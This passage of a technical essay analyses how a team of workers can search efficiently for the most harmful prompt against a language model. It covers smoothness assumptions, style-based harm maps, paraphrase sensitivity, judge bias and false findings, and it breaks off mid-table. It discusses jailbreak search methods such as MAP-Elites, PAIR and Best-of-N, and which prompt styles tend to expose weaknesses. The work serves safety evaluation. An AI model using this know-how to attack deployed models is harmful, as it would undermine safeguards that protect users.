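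Zhang and colleagues also measured how much time a larger team saved. On the code-optimisation task, they kept the total at one billion tokens and increased the number of workers from 1 to 15. The running time fell from 98.1 hours to 14.8, a speed-up of 6.6, and the final programs were almost equally good at 1,109 and 1,107 cycles. On four larger software tasks, the average speed-up was 7.3, but the best number of workers varied by task. Most of these configurations were run only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

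Of the measurements here, these figures correspond most closely to the conclusion of the six-premise argument, which also divides a fixed amount of work among the workers. A speed-up of about 7 from 15 workers is useful, though it is less than half the ideal.

### From software to prompts

The software results transfer only partly to red-teaming. Code is already organized into files and directories, so a team has an obvious way to divide it before starting. Agents can also read the code to work out where flaws are likely. A worker attacking a language model through prompts usually sees only the responses and has no ready-made way to divide up the possible prompts.

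The goals also differ. The security agents were counting distinct flaws, so a second flaw was worth about as much as the first. A search for the worst prompt has to rank its successes, which requires replication because a prompt may succeed on one try and fail on the next. An agent can usually reproduce a confirmed software flaw at will. The number of flaws found per million tokens is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a team could replicate and rank successful prompts.

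The evidence about identical choices probably transfers best, because writing a prompt is more like choosing a story title than inspecting a file. Agents built on the same model chose the same titles without any guidance, so a red team that simply launches 100 copies of one attacking model should expect many of them to start with similar ideas.

A team may also have trouble noticing when its workers duplicate effort. Two reports of the same software flaw usually point to the same lines of code, but two prompts with no sentence in common may exploit the same weakness in the target. Dziemian and colleagues could remove exact repeats from Gray Swan's competition data, but a shared log can reveal this less obvious duplication only if the team can measure how similar prompts are.

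## Is harm smooth over prompts?

Prompt similarity is used to rule out prompts as well as to spot duplicates. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the team rules out most prompts without sending them to the target, because the representatives of their cells scored badly. This is safe only if the covering tree groups prompts in a way that reflects how harmful they are. P2, P3 and P4 assume that it does.

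### A condition on one path

P3 is weaker than it may sound. Grill, Valko and Munos, in *Parallel Optimistic Optimization*, describe it as a one-sided condition along the path of cells that contain the maximum. It does not use a distance between options, and it lets $f$ vary arbitrarily in the rest of the tree.

Chen and colleagues' proof needs P3 only for the representatives of the cells on that path. The team always splits the root, so for a search to depth 5, P3 has to hold for only five prompts. With $\nu_1 = \rho = 1/2$, as in the dial example, and a worst prompt that always succeeds, these prompts must score at least 0.75, 0.88, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98 at depths 1 to 5.

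That is still a strong requirement for a well-defended model, because the representative at depth 1 stands for half of all prompts and will probably score close to 0.

P3 is useful to the team only if it holds with constants small enough to let workers discard cells early. Larger constants make P3 easier to satisfy, but they also widen the margin for discarding a cell, which is $3\nu_1\rho^h$. Harm scores never exceed 1, so at any depth where $\nu_1\rho^h$ is at least 1, P3 is automatically true and the team can't discard anything. For prompts of twenty word pieces, a tree that ended in single prompts would have more than 312 levels, and constants that made P3 automatic at every level would force the workers to test every prompt.

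Safer constants also weaken P4. With two children per cell, the near-optimality dimension $d$ can be as large as $\ln 2/\ln(1/\rho)$. This maximum is 1 for $\rho = 0.5$, 6.6 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 13.5 for $\rho = 0.95$. At those values of $d$, halving the loss takes about 8, 380 and 47,000 times as many queries.

Some functions fall too sharply near their maximum for any constants $\nu_1$ and $\rho < 1$ to bound the drop by $\nu_1\rho^h$ at every depth $h$. Grill and colleagues give the example of $1/\ln x$, which approaches its maximum of 0 as $x$ approaches 0. In the cell from 0 to $2^{-h}$, it falls by $1/(h\ln 2)$, which is 0.14 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 20. Over the same ten levels, $\nu_1\rho^h$ with $\rho = 1/2$ shrinks by a factor of about 1,000.

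### Turning text into coordinates

Raw prompt text is a poor basis for a search tree. If distance is the number of tokens that differ between two prompts, a request is close to its negation and far from a paraphrase that shares no words with it. A 20-token prompt also has about a million neighbours that differ from it in one token, and most of them are nonsense.

Sorting prompts by their opening words does no better. After about 296 levels, the cell containing the worst prompt would hold every prompt that shares its first nineteen pieces. Some of the 50,000 possible final pieces would make the request harmless, so $f$ could still fall from $f^*$ to almost 0 inside that cell.

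A team can instead give each prompt coordinates. A descriptor maps a prompt to a few numbers, such as how formal or indirect it is. An embedding maps it to hundreds or thousands of numbers, computed by a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The team can then halve the range of one coordinate at a time, as on the dial. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explicitly apply their claim that harm is continuous to coordinates like these, not to the text itself.

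An embedding keeps more of the meaning, but it has too many coordinates for a tree to divide finely. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding with 3,072 coordinates. Twenty levels of splitting produce a million cells but divide at most 20 coordinates, so two prompts in the same cell can differ greatly in the other 3,052. A short descriptor has few enough coordinates to divide finely, but it leaves out most of the differences between prompts.

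Many prompts share the same descriptor value, so a value has no harm score of its own. Suppose a worker generates a fresh prompt with descriptor $z$ for every query. The scores then average out to

$$F(z) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x \text{ generated with descriptor } z]$$

Differences between the prompts become part of the noise, and the theory applies to $F$ if $F$ satisfies the other premises. But the guarantee then applies to the maximum of $F$, which may be far below $f^*$. If one prompt in a hundred at some value of $z$ scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.02, $F(z)$ is about 0.03, so the search would select a value where every prompt scores 0.2 over this one.

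$F$ also depends on the generator. Two workers with different attacking models would write different prompts for the same $z$ and so measure different functions, which violates P6. Using one fixed prompt per cell avoids this, but that prompt's score may represent the cell poorly.

The worker also has to turn a chosen point back into text. It can ask a model for a prompt that is "more indirect", but the result may belong in another cell. With an embedding, the point halfway between two prompts may not correspond to any sensible text. P2 requires a representative for every cell, but the worker may be unable to find one for some cells.

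A team could avoid both difficulties by first writing a long list of prompts, then repeatedly splitting it into two groups of similar prompts. Every cell would then contain a real prompt, and each prompt would keep its own score. However, $f^*$ would be the score of the worst prompt on the list, so the search could find a very harmful prompt only if somebody had already written it.

### A map of three models

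Munshi and colleagues produced the most direct evidence on the shape of harm over a descriptor. They used a language model to score each prompt from 0 to 1 on two aspects of its style. One was how indirect the request was, from a plain question to an elaborate metaphor. The other was how much authority the writer claimed, from none to that of an administrator. They divided the resulting square into a 25 × 25 grid.

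Their search method, MAP-Elites, stores one prompt per cell. At each step, it picks a stored prompt at random, alters it, sends the new version to the target and scores the response. It stores the new prompt in the cell that matches the prompt's style if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring prompt. Half of the alterations shifted the prompt along one of the two axes. The rest included paraphrasing it, combining it with another prompt and swapping some of its nouns.

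The search began with 100 prompts and queried each target 15,000 times at a temperature of 0.7. Two judge models scored every response in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score counted.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 625 | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Filled cells scoring above 0.5 | 370 (93.9%) | 146 (64.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Mean of the stored scores | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
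| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Munshi and colleagues conclude that model behaviour forms smooth surfaces, with harmful prompts gathered in broad "basins", but they also report abrupt changes in score at particular levels of authority. They call the map of GPT-OSS-20B "rough" and "fragmented", and small changes in style can switch that model between high and low scores. Its surface plot has peaks of 1.0 among valleys near 0. The map of Llama-3-8B is mostly a high plateau, and that of GPT-5-Mini is nearly flat.

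Some of the abrupt changes may come from how the grid was filled. A language model asked for a number between 0 and 1 often gives a round one. If the style scorer returned only multiples of 0.05, four of the 25 rows would never receive a prompt, those centred on authority levels of 0.18, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.78. The last three are close to the narrow low-scoring channels that Munshi and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B, at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Counting the queries in each row would show whether this is the explanation.

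GPT-5-Mini's map may also look flat partly because of the scoring. The settings give equal weight to the judges' yes/no votes and their average confidence. If neither judge ever voted "unsafe", no score could exceed 0.5, which is the highest score observed. That would still be a good result for the model, but it would make the surface look more regular than the model's actual behaviour.

A more serious problem for P3 is that each cell keeps the best score found, not a mean. P3 limits how low scores can go inside the worst prompt's cell, which a record of the highest scores can't show. Taking the best of many noisy results also inflates the map's scores. The search made about 38 queries per filled cell on Llama-3-8B. If every prompt had a harm score of only 0.07 and the judges answered yes or no, 38 tries would produce at least one success in about 94% of cells. The real scores were not yes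 or no, and Llama-3-8B may well be as vulnerable as the map suggests, but the map alone can't distinguish a region of very harmful prompts from a region of mostly harmless ones.

The results also depend heavily on the generator. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues ran PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly revises a prompt. With the same grid and budget, PAIR filled 395 cells, and only 73 of them (18.5%) scored above 0.5, compared with 64.3% for MAP-Elites. Results can vary between runs of the same method, too. In three shorter runs on another target, Mistral Large 3, the share of cells filled averaged 27.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points.

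Between 28% and 64% of cells stayed empty in the three main maps. Some of these may be styles for which the search never produced a prompt, which would be a problem for P2. Others may have received only prompts that scored below 0.05, the minimum for filling an empty cell. Random sampling filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B but only five on GPT-OSS-20B. A prompt's style doesn't depend on the target, so a difference this large suggests that low-scoring prompts were left out of the map. The shares above 0.5 would then be too high.

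For P4, the best score in each cell is the right quantity, because $d$ depends on how many cells contain at least one nearly worst prompt. But $d$ measures how fast that count grows as the cells shrink, which a single grid size cannot show. On Llama-3-8B, the count would probably grow almost as fast as the number of cells. That would make $d$ large, but it would matter little because nearly any region would contain a prompt bad enough to return. Random sampling reached a top score of 1.00 on Llama-3-8B and 0.97 on GPT-OSS-20B, so a red team that wanted only the worst prompt would have gained very little from the map.

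### The reported Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant $L$ means that the score changes between two points by at most $L$ times the distance between them. With a valid $L$, the workers would have the constants for P3. Munshi and colleagues assume in their mathematical argument that such a constant exists. They estimate it at 6.75 for Llama-3-8B without explaining how, and give no estimate for GPT-OSS-20B, where smoothness is most in doubt.

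They use the estimate to argue that no continuous rewriting of prompts can remove the basins, and report that three defences never violated their bound. The lack of violations is weak support for the value of 6.75, because the bound is too loose to test over most of the grid. It starts at 0.5 and falls by 89 to 155 per unit of distance from the nearest safe prompt, so it drops below zero within about 0.006, or a seventh of a cell's width, and no result beyond that distance could violate it.

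Even if 6.75 is right, it would help the workers only a little. If distance is the larger of the two differences in style and each cell is represented by its centre, the margin for dropping a cell on an 8 × 8 grid would be $3 \times 6.75/16$, or about 1.27. That is more than the whole range of scores, so the team couldn't drop any cells at this stage. On a 16 × 16 grid the margin would be 0.63, but the team would have to test all 256 cells before it could drop any. With ten coordinates and the same constant, it would have to test about a trillion cells.

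Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, estimate $L$ from a grid. They divide each coordinate into $k$ intervals, estimate the mean score in every cell, and multiply the largest difference between neighbouring cells by $k$. If $f$ has bounded second derivatives, the result approaches $L$ as the grid gets finer and, apart from noise, never exceeds it.

This requires smoothness over the whole space, a much stronger condition than P3, but it also suggests a way to test for smoothness. If the harm score is smooth, the estimate should converge as the grid gets finer. If the score jumps by 0.8 at some boundary, the estimate will grow from about 20 with 25 intervals to about 40 with 50. The test needs mean scores. Estimating 625 of them to within 0.05, at the 738 queries per cell given earlier, would take about 460,000 queries, thirty times Munshi and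 colleagues' budget for each model.

### How much a change of wording matters

Experiments that reword prompts can test smoothness without a grid, since a good tree should put paraphrases in the same small cell. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version. The average share of unsafe responses ranged only from 8% to 13% across the forms. But depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe response in at least one other.

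Chance doesn't explain these changes. Zhou and colleagues repeated each original prompt five times at temperature 0 on two of the models, and no safe request became unsafe.

Failures across the five forms are still correlated. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of the requests produced an unsafe response in their original form, and 27.8% did in at least one form. The second figure would be about 42% if failures in the different forms were independent, and about 15% if the same requests always failed. The observed figure is roughly halfway between these, so the result for one wording helps predict the results for the others but is far from decisive.

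Across the five models, a request that failed in any form failed in between two and three of its five forms on average. If the team tested one of those forms at random as the cell's representative, it would therefore get a safe response nearly half the time and might drop a cell that contained a harmful prompt. Testing three forms instead of one would have caught about 85% of the vulnerable requests. A team could reduce this risk by testing several representatives per cell, but that would require more queries.

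Zhou and colleagues' design may exaggerate the jumps a red team would find. At temperature 0, nearly every prompt has a harm score of 0 or 1, so any change in score goes from one extreme to the other. Two wordings that score 0 and 1 this way might score 0.4 and 0.6 at an ordinary temperature. Translation is also a bigger change than swapping a word or two, and the models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer recent.

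Some models also refuse one phrasing of a harmless request and accept another with the same meaning. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found this using about 10,000 prompts that sound risky but are harmless, grouped into close paraphrases. It identified refusals by searching for words such as "sorry", which can miscount them, and refusing a harmless request is not itself a harm. But refusals keep most harm scores low, so if refusals vary between close paraphrases, harm scores probably do too.

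Some studies find that paraphrasing has little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested paraphrases of 285 prompts that asked a model which of two subjects to deal with first, and found no statistically reliable change in the average behaviour of four models. This is weaker evidence for smoothness than it seems, because individual requests in Zhou and colleagues' study changed from safe to unsafe even though the averages there also barely moved.

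Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt format comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in twelve formats. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across formats under a rigid scoring rule, but only 0.005 when another model judged the answers. The rigid rule had often marked correct answers wrong because of how they were phrased.

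Better scoring did not remove the effect of format on individual questions. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the science questions, 14% of the questions had correct answers in some formats and wrong answers in others. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 27%. A search for the worst prompt depends on individual scores, so the low variation in the average provides limited reassurance.

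Measured harm also depends on how responses are scored. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the responses and the judge model fixed and changed only the wording of the judge's instructions. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 moved from 13.3% to 37.5%. Different instructions define different functions, so a team has to fix the judge's instructions before it can ask whether $f$ is smooth.

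Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring smoothness directly. For 239 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, they compared each prompt's accuracy with its position in the embedding. They then estimated how quickly the correlation between two prompts' accuracies falls with distance.

| Task | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
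| Financial formulas | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Use of everyday apps | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 0.86 | 0.64 |

On the labelling task, a prompt's score helps predict the scores of prompts quite far away. On the other two tasks, most of that predictive value is gone by a distance of 0.3. Smoothness therefore depends on the task even when the embedding and the target model stay the same, so a team cannot safely reuse smoothness constants from one kind of harm for another.

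These figures may overstate how smooth harm is over prompts in red-teaming. Each accuracy is an average over many test questions, which evens out jumps on any one of them, and the figures cover only prompts that performed well enough for the search to keep. A correlation also describes typical pairs of prompts, while P3 depends on a few particular prompts near the maximum. The curve that Zhu and colleagues fitted implies that typical differences grow with the square root of distance when prompts are close together. A worker relying on this curve would assume $\beta = 1/2$, one of the more cautious settings discussed earlier, and would need much smaller cells than for a smooth peak.

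### Searching without the constants

Even if some useful constants satisfy P3, the team may not know them. Grill and colleagues' parallel optimistic optimization (POO) then tries several guesses at once:

1. Choose upper limits, $\nu_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\max}$, for the two constants.
2. Start several copies of HOO, each with $\nu_{\max}$ and a different value of $\rho$ up to $\rho_{\max}$.
3. Give every copy the same number of queries, and add copies as the total grows.
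4. Find the copy with the highest average score and return the deepest prompt it tried.

The number of copies grows only with $\ln n$. With two children per cell, $\rho_{\max} = 0.9$ and 10,000 queries, POO needs about 23 copies. Many of them test the same options, so they can share results. In one of Grill and colleagues' experiments, only two copies out of 100 needed new evaluations.

The experiments also show why a single guess for $\rho$ is risky. HOO explored too little and got stuck when $\rho$ was low, and it wasted queries when $\rho$ was high. POO did almost as well as HOO with the best $\rho$.

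Its expected loss is at most

$$\kappa\left(\frac{\ln^2 n}{n}\right)^{1/(d+2)}$$

which has one more factor of $\ln n$ inside the brackets than the bound for HOO with the right constants. At 10,000 queries, this multiplies the bound by about 3 if $d = 0$ and by 1.4 if $d = 5$. The constant $\kappa$ can matter more. It grows like $(\nu_{\max}/\nu_1)^{D}$, where $D = \ln 2/\ln(1/\rho_{\max})$ for a tree with two children per cell. With $\rho_{\max} = 0.9$, setting $\nu_{\max}$ at twice the necessary value multiplies the bound by nearly 100.

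POO needs each copy to have small cumulative regret under P3 alone, which nobody had proved for HOO. Shang and colleagues fixed this by using HCT for the copies, then introduced a more general method, general parallel optimization (GPO). GPO can run copies of any suitable algorithm, even if its only guarantee is for its loss. Chen and colleagues' algorithm has such a guarantee.

In principle, a team could run the level-by-level search once for each guess and compare the resulting prompts using fresh queries. Comparing 23 prompts to within 0.05, with a 5% chance of any error, takes about 31,000 queries, or 314 for each of 100 workers. The extra guesses require more queries whether one worker or a team runs the search, so they need not reduce the speed-up from working in parallel.

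This efficient solution exists because red-teaming aims for a low loss rather than low cumulative regret. Locatelli and Carpentier proved that, for cumulative regret, no algorithm can match the best rates for several levels of smoothness at once without knowing which applies, as Hadiji (2019) explains in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*. On a dial, the best possible regret over $n$ queries grows like $n^{2/3}$ if $f$ falls in proportion to the distance from its maximum, and like $n^{3/4}$ if it falls in proportion to the square root of that distance. An algorithm that achieves $n^{2/3}$ on all functions of the first kind must have regret of at least order $n^{7/9}$ on some function of the second kind.

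To keep regret low on a smooth function, an algorithm can make only a few queries in regions that look poor. A rougher function could have a narrow peak in one of those regions, and the algorithm would miss it. When only the loss counts, a worker can explore those regions without penalty.

Related results hold for contextual bandits, where the best option depends on information that arrives before each choice, such as a patient's age. Gur, Momeni and Wager (2021), in *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits*, proved that adapting to unknown smoothness is impossible in general but possible if the function is "self-similar". Roughly, this rules out functions that look smooth at coarse scales but are rough at fine ones. A target that refuses almost everything but has one narrow weakness would not be self-similar. Ma and Cai (2025), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards*, reached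 the same conclusion about adaptation for a model in which each option's reward depends on a single combination of the available information.

POO and GPO find good options without being given the constants $\nu_1$ and $\rho$, but they don't show how good those options are. Gur and colleagues cite an older result that, in general, nobody can construct error bands around an unknown function that automatically become as narrow as its smoothness allows. A red team that doesn't know the constants can run a search with a good rate and still be unable to quantify its loss.

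### Why the workers need the same constants

In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the constants determine both how many times to test each prompt and which cells to drop. Suppose half the workers use $\nu_1 = 1/2$ and the other half use $\nu_1 = 1/4$, with $\rho = 1/2$. At depth 3, their margins for dropping a cell are 0.19 and 0.09. If a cell's estimate is 0.15 below the best, the first group splits the cell and the second drops it.

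From then on, only half of the team tests that cell's children. The children's estimates use half the planned queries, so the typical error is about 40% larger and the guarantee no longer holds. If the second group dropped the cell containing the worst prompt, its later queries would not help find that prompt.

Estimating the constants together is also more accurate, since the team can combine everyone's scores, but it uses up queries before the main search starts. In simulations with two players and 100,000 rounds, Parada and colleagues found that estimating the Lipschitz constant improved the final result when its true value was 1,000, because the default grid was far too coarse, but made little difference when the true value was 1. A team using POO or GPO can skip this stage if everyone works from the same list of guesses.

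### An isolated harmful prompt

The previous section considered a million prompts, exactly one of which is harmful and always succeeds. Until a worker tests that prompt, a tree search has nothing to guide it. HOO spreads its queries across the tree and finds the prompt no sooner, on average, than a worker that samples at random without repeats.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm does far worse because it retests every prompt that fails. With the constants from the dial example, all the cells tie, so the team can never drop any. One worker would need about 830,000 queries to finish depth 5 and would have tested only 63 different prompts. With the same number of queries, a worker sampling at random without repeats would have an 83% chance of finding the harmful prompt.

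A team can still search faster than one worker here by dividing the list, but the tree doesn't help. Real weaknesses are probably less isolated, since the requests Zhou and colleagues found vulnerable were usually vulnerable in more than one wording. But those were ordinary requests, and the worst prompt for a well-defended model may have fewer harmful neighbours.

A cleverer algorithm would not help find a truly isolated prompt. In *X-Armed Bandits*, Bubeck and colleagues remark that with uncountably many options, no strategy succeeds on every problem without some assumption about $f$. In practice, the same is true of a finite set of prompts too large to test in full.

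## Is the noise the kind the theory assumes?

The guarantee Chen and colleagues proved depends on the workers' average scores being accurate. P5 is meant to ensure this by requiring that scores lie between 0 and 1 and average out to $f(x)$, that one score does not influence another, and that $f$ stays the same for the whole search.

### Repeated queries as coin flips

A language model can satisfy P5 almost exactly if its version and settings never change and each query opens a new conversation. The model then draws every response to a given prompt $x$ from the same distribution, and a judge with a fixed rule scores each response 0 or 1. The scores for $x$ are independent, and each is 1 with probability $f(x)$.

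Bubeck and colleagues require that scores fall within a fixed range and that, once the worker has chosen a prompt, its score does not depend on earlier queries. The noise can have any distribution that keeps scores within that range, and it can be larger for some prompts than for others.

A team should still check that its repeated samples are independent. If the system returns a stored response, or every worker uses the same random seed, a hundred workers may record the same sample a hundred times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ruled this out before measuring anything, then found harmful responses at every temperature tested, even with the prompt and settings held constant.

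The noise is large enough to matter. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single responses from Llama 3.1 8B agreed 92.5% of the time with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt. The 20 responses came from several temperatures, so they do not estimate a single $f(x)$, but the result shows how often one query can mislead a worker. Averaging over many workers corrects this kind of error.

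### Judge bias

Averaging cannot correct a judge that is wrong in the same way each time. The first section defined $f(x)$ using the judge's scores, but a red team cares about real harm, as an expert "oracle" would score it. Let $f(x)$ now be the average oracle score and $b(x)$ the judge's bias on prompt $x$. The workers' averages then approach $f(x) + b(x)$, and the search looks for the prompt that maximizes this sum, which favors prompts that the judge scores too high.

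Suppose the bias is never larger than $B$ in either direction, and the search returns a prompt $\hat{x}$ whose judged harm is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest. If $x^*$ is the truly worst prompt, then

$$f(\hat{x}) \geq f(\hat{x}) + b(\hat{x}) - B \geq f(x^*) + b(x^*) - \varepsilon - B \geq f^* - \varepsilon - 2B$$

The judge can add at most $2B$ to the loss, up to $B$ from overrating the returned prompt and up to $B$ from underrating the worst one. For example, with $B = 0.2$, the judge might score a prompt with a real harm score of 0.6 at 0.40 and one with a real score of 0.21 at 0.41. The team would then return the second prompt and lose 0.39. More workers would not reduce this loss, because they would only make the team more certain that the judge scores the second prompt higher.

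A bias that is the same for every prompt does no damage, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Constant error rates are nearly as harmless. If the judge flags a fraction $\alpha$ of harmless responses and misses a fraction $\beta$ of harmful ones, whatever the prompt, the average judged score is

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)f(x)$$

The ranking stays the same as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1. But the differences between prompts shrink, so by Hoeffding's inequality the team needs $1/(1-\alpha-\beta)^2$ times as many queries to tell them apart.

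*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. HarmBench's judge is a model trained for this task, and the others are general chat models. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that people agreed with, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last two columns are derived from Gao's figures.

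| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmless responses flagged | Queries needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | About 350 |

The chat models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current frontier model would probably do much better. Even the older GPT-4 did much better in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). When checked against three experts on 100 examples, it wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless responses and missed 13.2% of harmful ones. At those error rates, a team would need about 1.5 times as many queries as with a perfect judge.

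Error rates are not constant. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the same HarmBench classifier flagged only 0.3% of 12 million responses from one model. Unless most of those responses were harmful, its false-positive rate must have been far below 16%. A second judge flagged 4.4% of the same responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising violent content. A search across both topics could therefore underrate the financial prompts, no matter how many workers it used.

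A judge's mistakes can also follow a pattern that a search would exploit. When people checked 500 of the judge's verdicts for *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, they found 43 false positives and only 3 false negatives. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as an explanation of the danger. A search guided by this judge would favor prompts that produce long, helpful refusals.

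The most worrying evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for responses to several automated attack methods. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four safety judges did little better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell as low as 45% for one combination of model and method. The set excluded easy refusals because it contained only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the result understates how well judges do on ordinary responses. It is still highly relevant to a red team, because a judge has also flagged the prompts at the top of the team's list.

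### Repairing a biased judge

One partial fix is to use different judges for searching and confirming. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, barred entrants from using its scoring judge in their methods, to stop them from overfitting to it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a fast judge to steer the search and sent each apparent success to five models from different companies, at least four of which had to agree. This removes many false positives with little extra work. But a harmful prompt that the first judge underrated never reaches the panel, so the half of the $2B$ that comes from missing the worst prompt remains.

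Correcting the scores themselves requires human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a set of human-labelled examples to correct a judge's overall rate, but this can't fix the ranking of prompts if the bias varies between them. A team also can't avoid the labels by fitting a statistical model of the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's scores alone do not determine how it responds to features of individual items, so the correction only reproduces the modeller's assumptions. Bias towards the first or second position in a pair is an exception, because swapping the order reveals it.

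Random human audits are more dependable. In the simplest version, people score a random sample of the responses to a prompt, and the team adds the average difference between the human and automated scores to the judge's mean. If the two disagree on 10% of responses, about 150 human scores can estimate the correction to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Reaching the same precision with human scores alone could take about 380. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a more refined method with judges that were biased, or that all failed on the same 8% of items. The method's results remained valid because they rely on the random audits, not on the judges' accuracy.

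In the dial example, auditing all 14 cells at the last level would take about 2,100 human scores. That is feasible, but it would not recover a cell that the team had dropped at an earlier level because of the judge's mistakes.

A team that knows $B$ can guard against this by adding $2B$ to its margin for dropping cells. The search then never drops the cell containing the worst prompt, and the loss is at most $3\nu_1\rho^h + 2B$. With $B = 0.1$ and the constants from the dial example, the extra margin is larger than the original margin from depth 3 onwards. The search must then keep many cells it would otherwise drop, and it still can't guarantee a loss below 0.2.

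Bandit algorithms for corrupted rewards do not remove the problem either. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, study an adversary who sees each choice and alters its score. Their measure of corruption, $C$, is the total size of these alterations over $T$ queries. If the worker knows $C$, it can widen its allowance for noise by $C$ divided by the number of times it has tried an option. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per query is then

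$$T^{-1/(d+2)} + \left(\frac{C}{T}\right)^{1/(d+1)}$$

If a judge has a bias of 0.1 on every query, $C/T$ stays at 0.1 however long the search runs, and the second term is 0.1 for $d = 0$, 0.46 for $d = 2$ and 0.68 for $d = 5$. Kang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of this order in the worst case, which includes large errors concentrated on a few options. Their method is useful against a brief fault. If the judge malfunctions completely for 100 queries out of a million, the second term is 0.0001 for $d = 0$ and about 0.05 for $d = 2$.

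### False findings among many prompts

Even a small error rate produces many false findings in a large search. If a team sends each of 10,000 harmless prompts once and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the team will have about 100 findings, all false. If it also tries ten prompts with a harm score of 0.5, the judge will flag about five of them, so fewer than one finding in twenty will be real.

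The solution is to send each flagged prompt 20 more times and count flags only in the new responses, since every prompt on the list already has one flag. A harmless prompt then gets five or more flags less than once in 500,000 cases, while a prompt with a harm score of 0.5 does so more than 99% of the time. Retesting 105 prompts takes 2,100 queries, about a fifth of the original number.

Retesting does not recover the five real weaknesses that happened to produce a safe response the first time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses how to choose which unflagged prompts to test again on a fixed budget. Its method ranks them using the results of a few initial samples and the similarities between prompts, without first estimating a harm score for each one.

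Selection inflates scores even when the judge is perfect. If 1,000 prompts all have a true harm score of 0.1 and each gets 20 queries, the highest-scoring one will usually have succeeded at least seven times, for an apparent score of 0.35 or more. Fresh samples from the chosen prompt give an unbiased estimate of its score.

Chen and colleagues' formula for the number of repeats already allows for this kind of luck without adding many repeats. At depth 5 in the dial example, comparing 14 cells takes only about a third more repeats per cell than testing one.

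Neither the formula nor retesting with the same judge helps if a prompt keeps producing the same kind of response and the judge misclassifies it each time. The judge in *SARSteer* would probably flag the same long refusals again. A team should retest with a different judge and preferably have people read the final candidates.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how much selection can distort a comparison of red-teaming methods. Best-of-N, one of these methods, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and under the usual rule it succeeds if the judge flags any response. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed.

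This adjustment can be too severe when a request has several flags. If 30% of flags are correct and their errors are independent, five flags have an 83% chance of including at least one genuine success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

### Errors that workers share

Chen and colleagues average the workers' results on the assumption that their errors are independent. Workers who use the same judge also share its mistakes. Suppose each of $m$ scores for a prompt has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of scores has correlation $c$. The variance of their mean is

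$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1 + (m-1)c\right)$$

Independent scores would give $\sigma^2/m$, so the team has the equivalent of only

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

independent workers. With $c = 0.2$, sixteen workers count as four. Adding more workers can never bring the total above $1/c$, which in this case is five.

| Workers | $c = 0.001$ | $c = 0.05$ | $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
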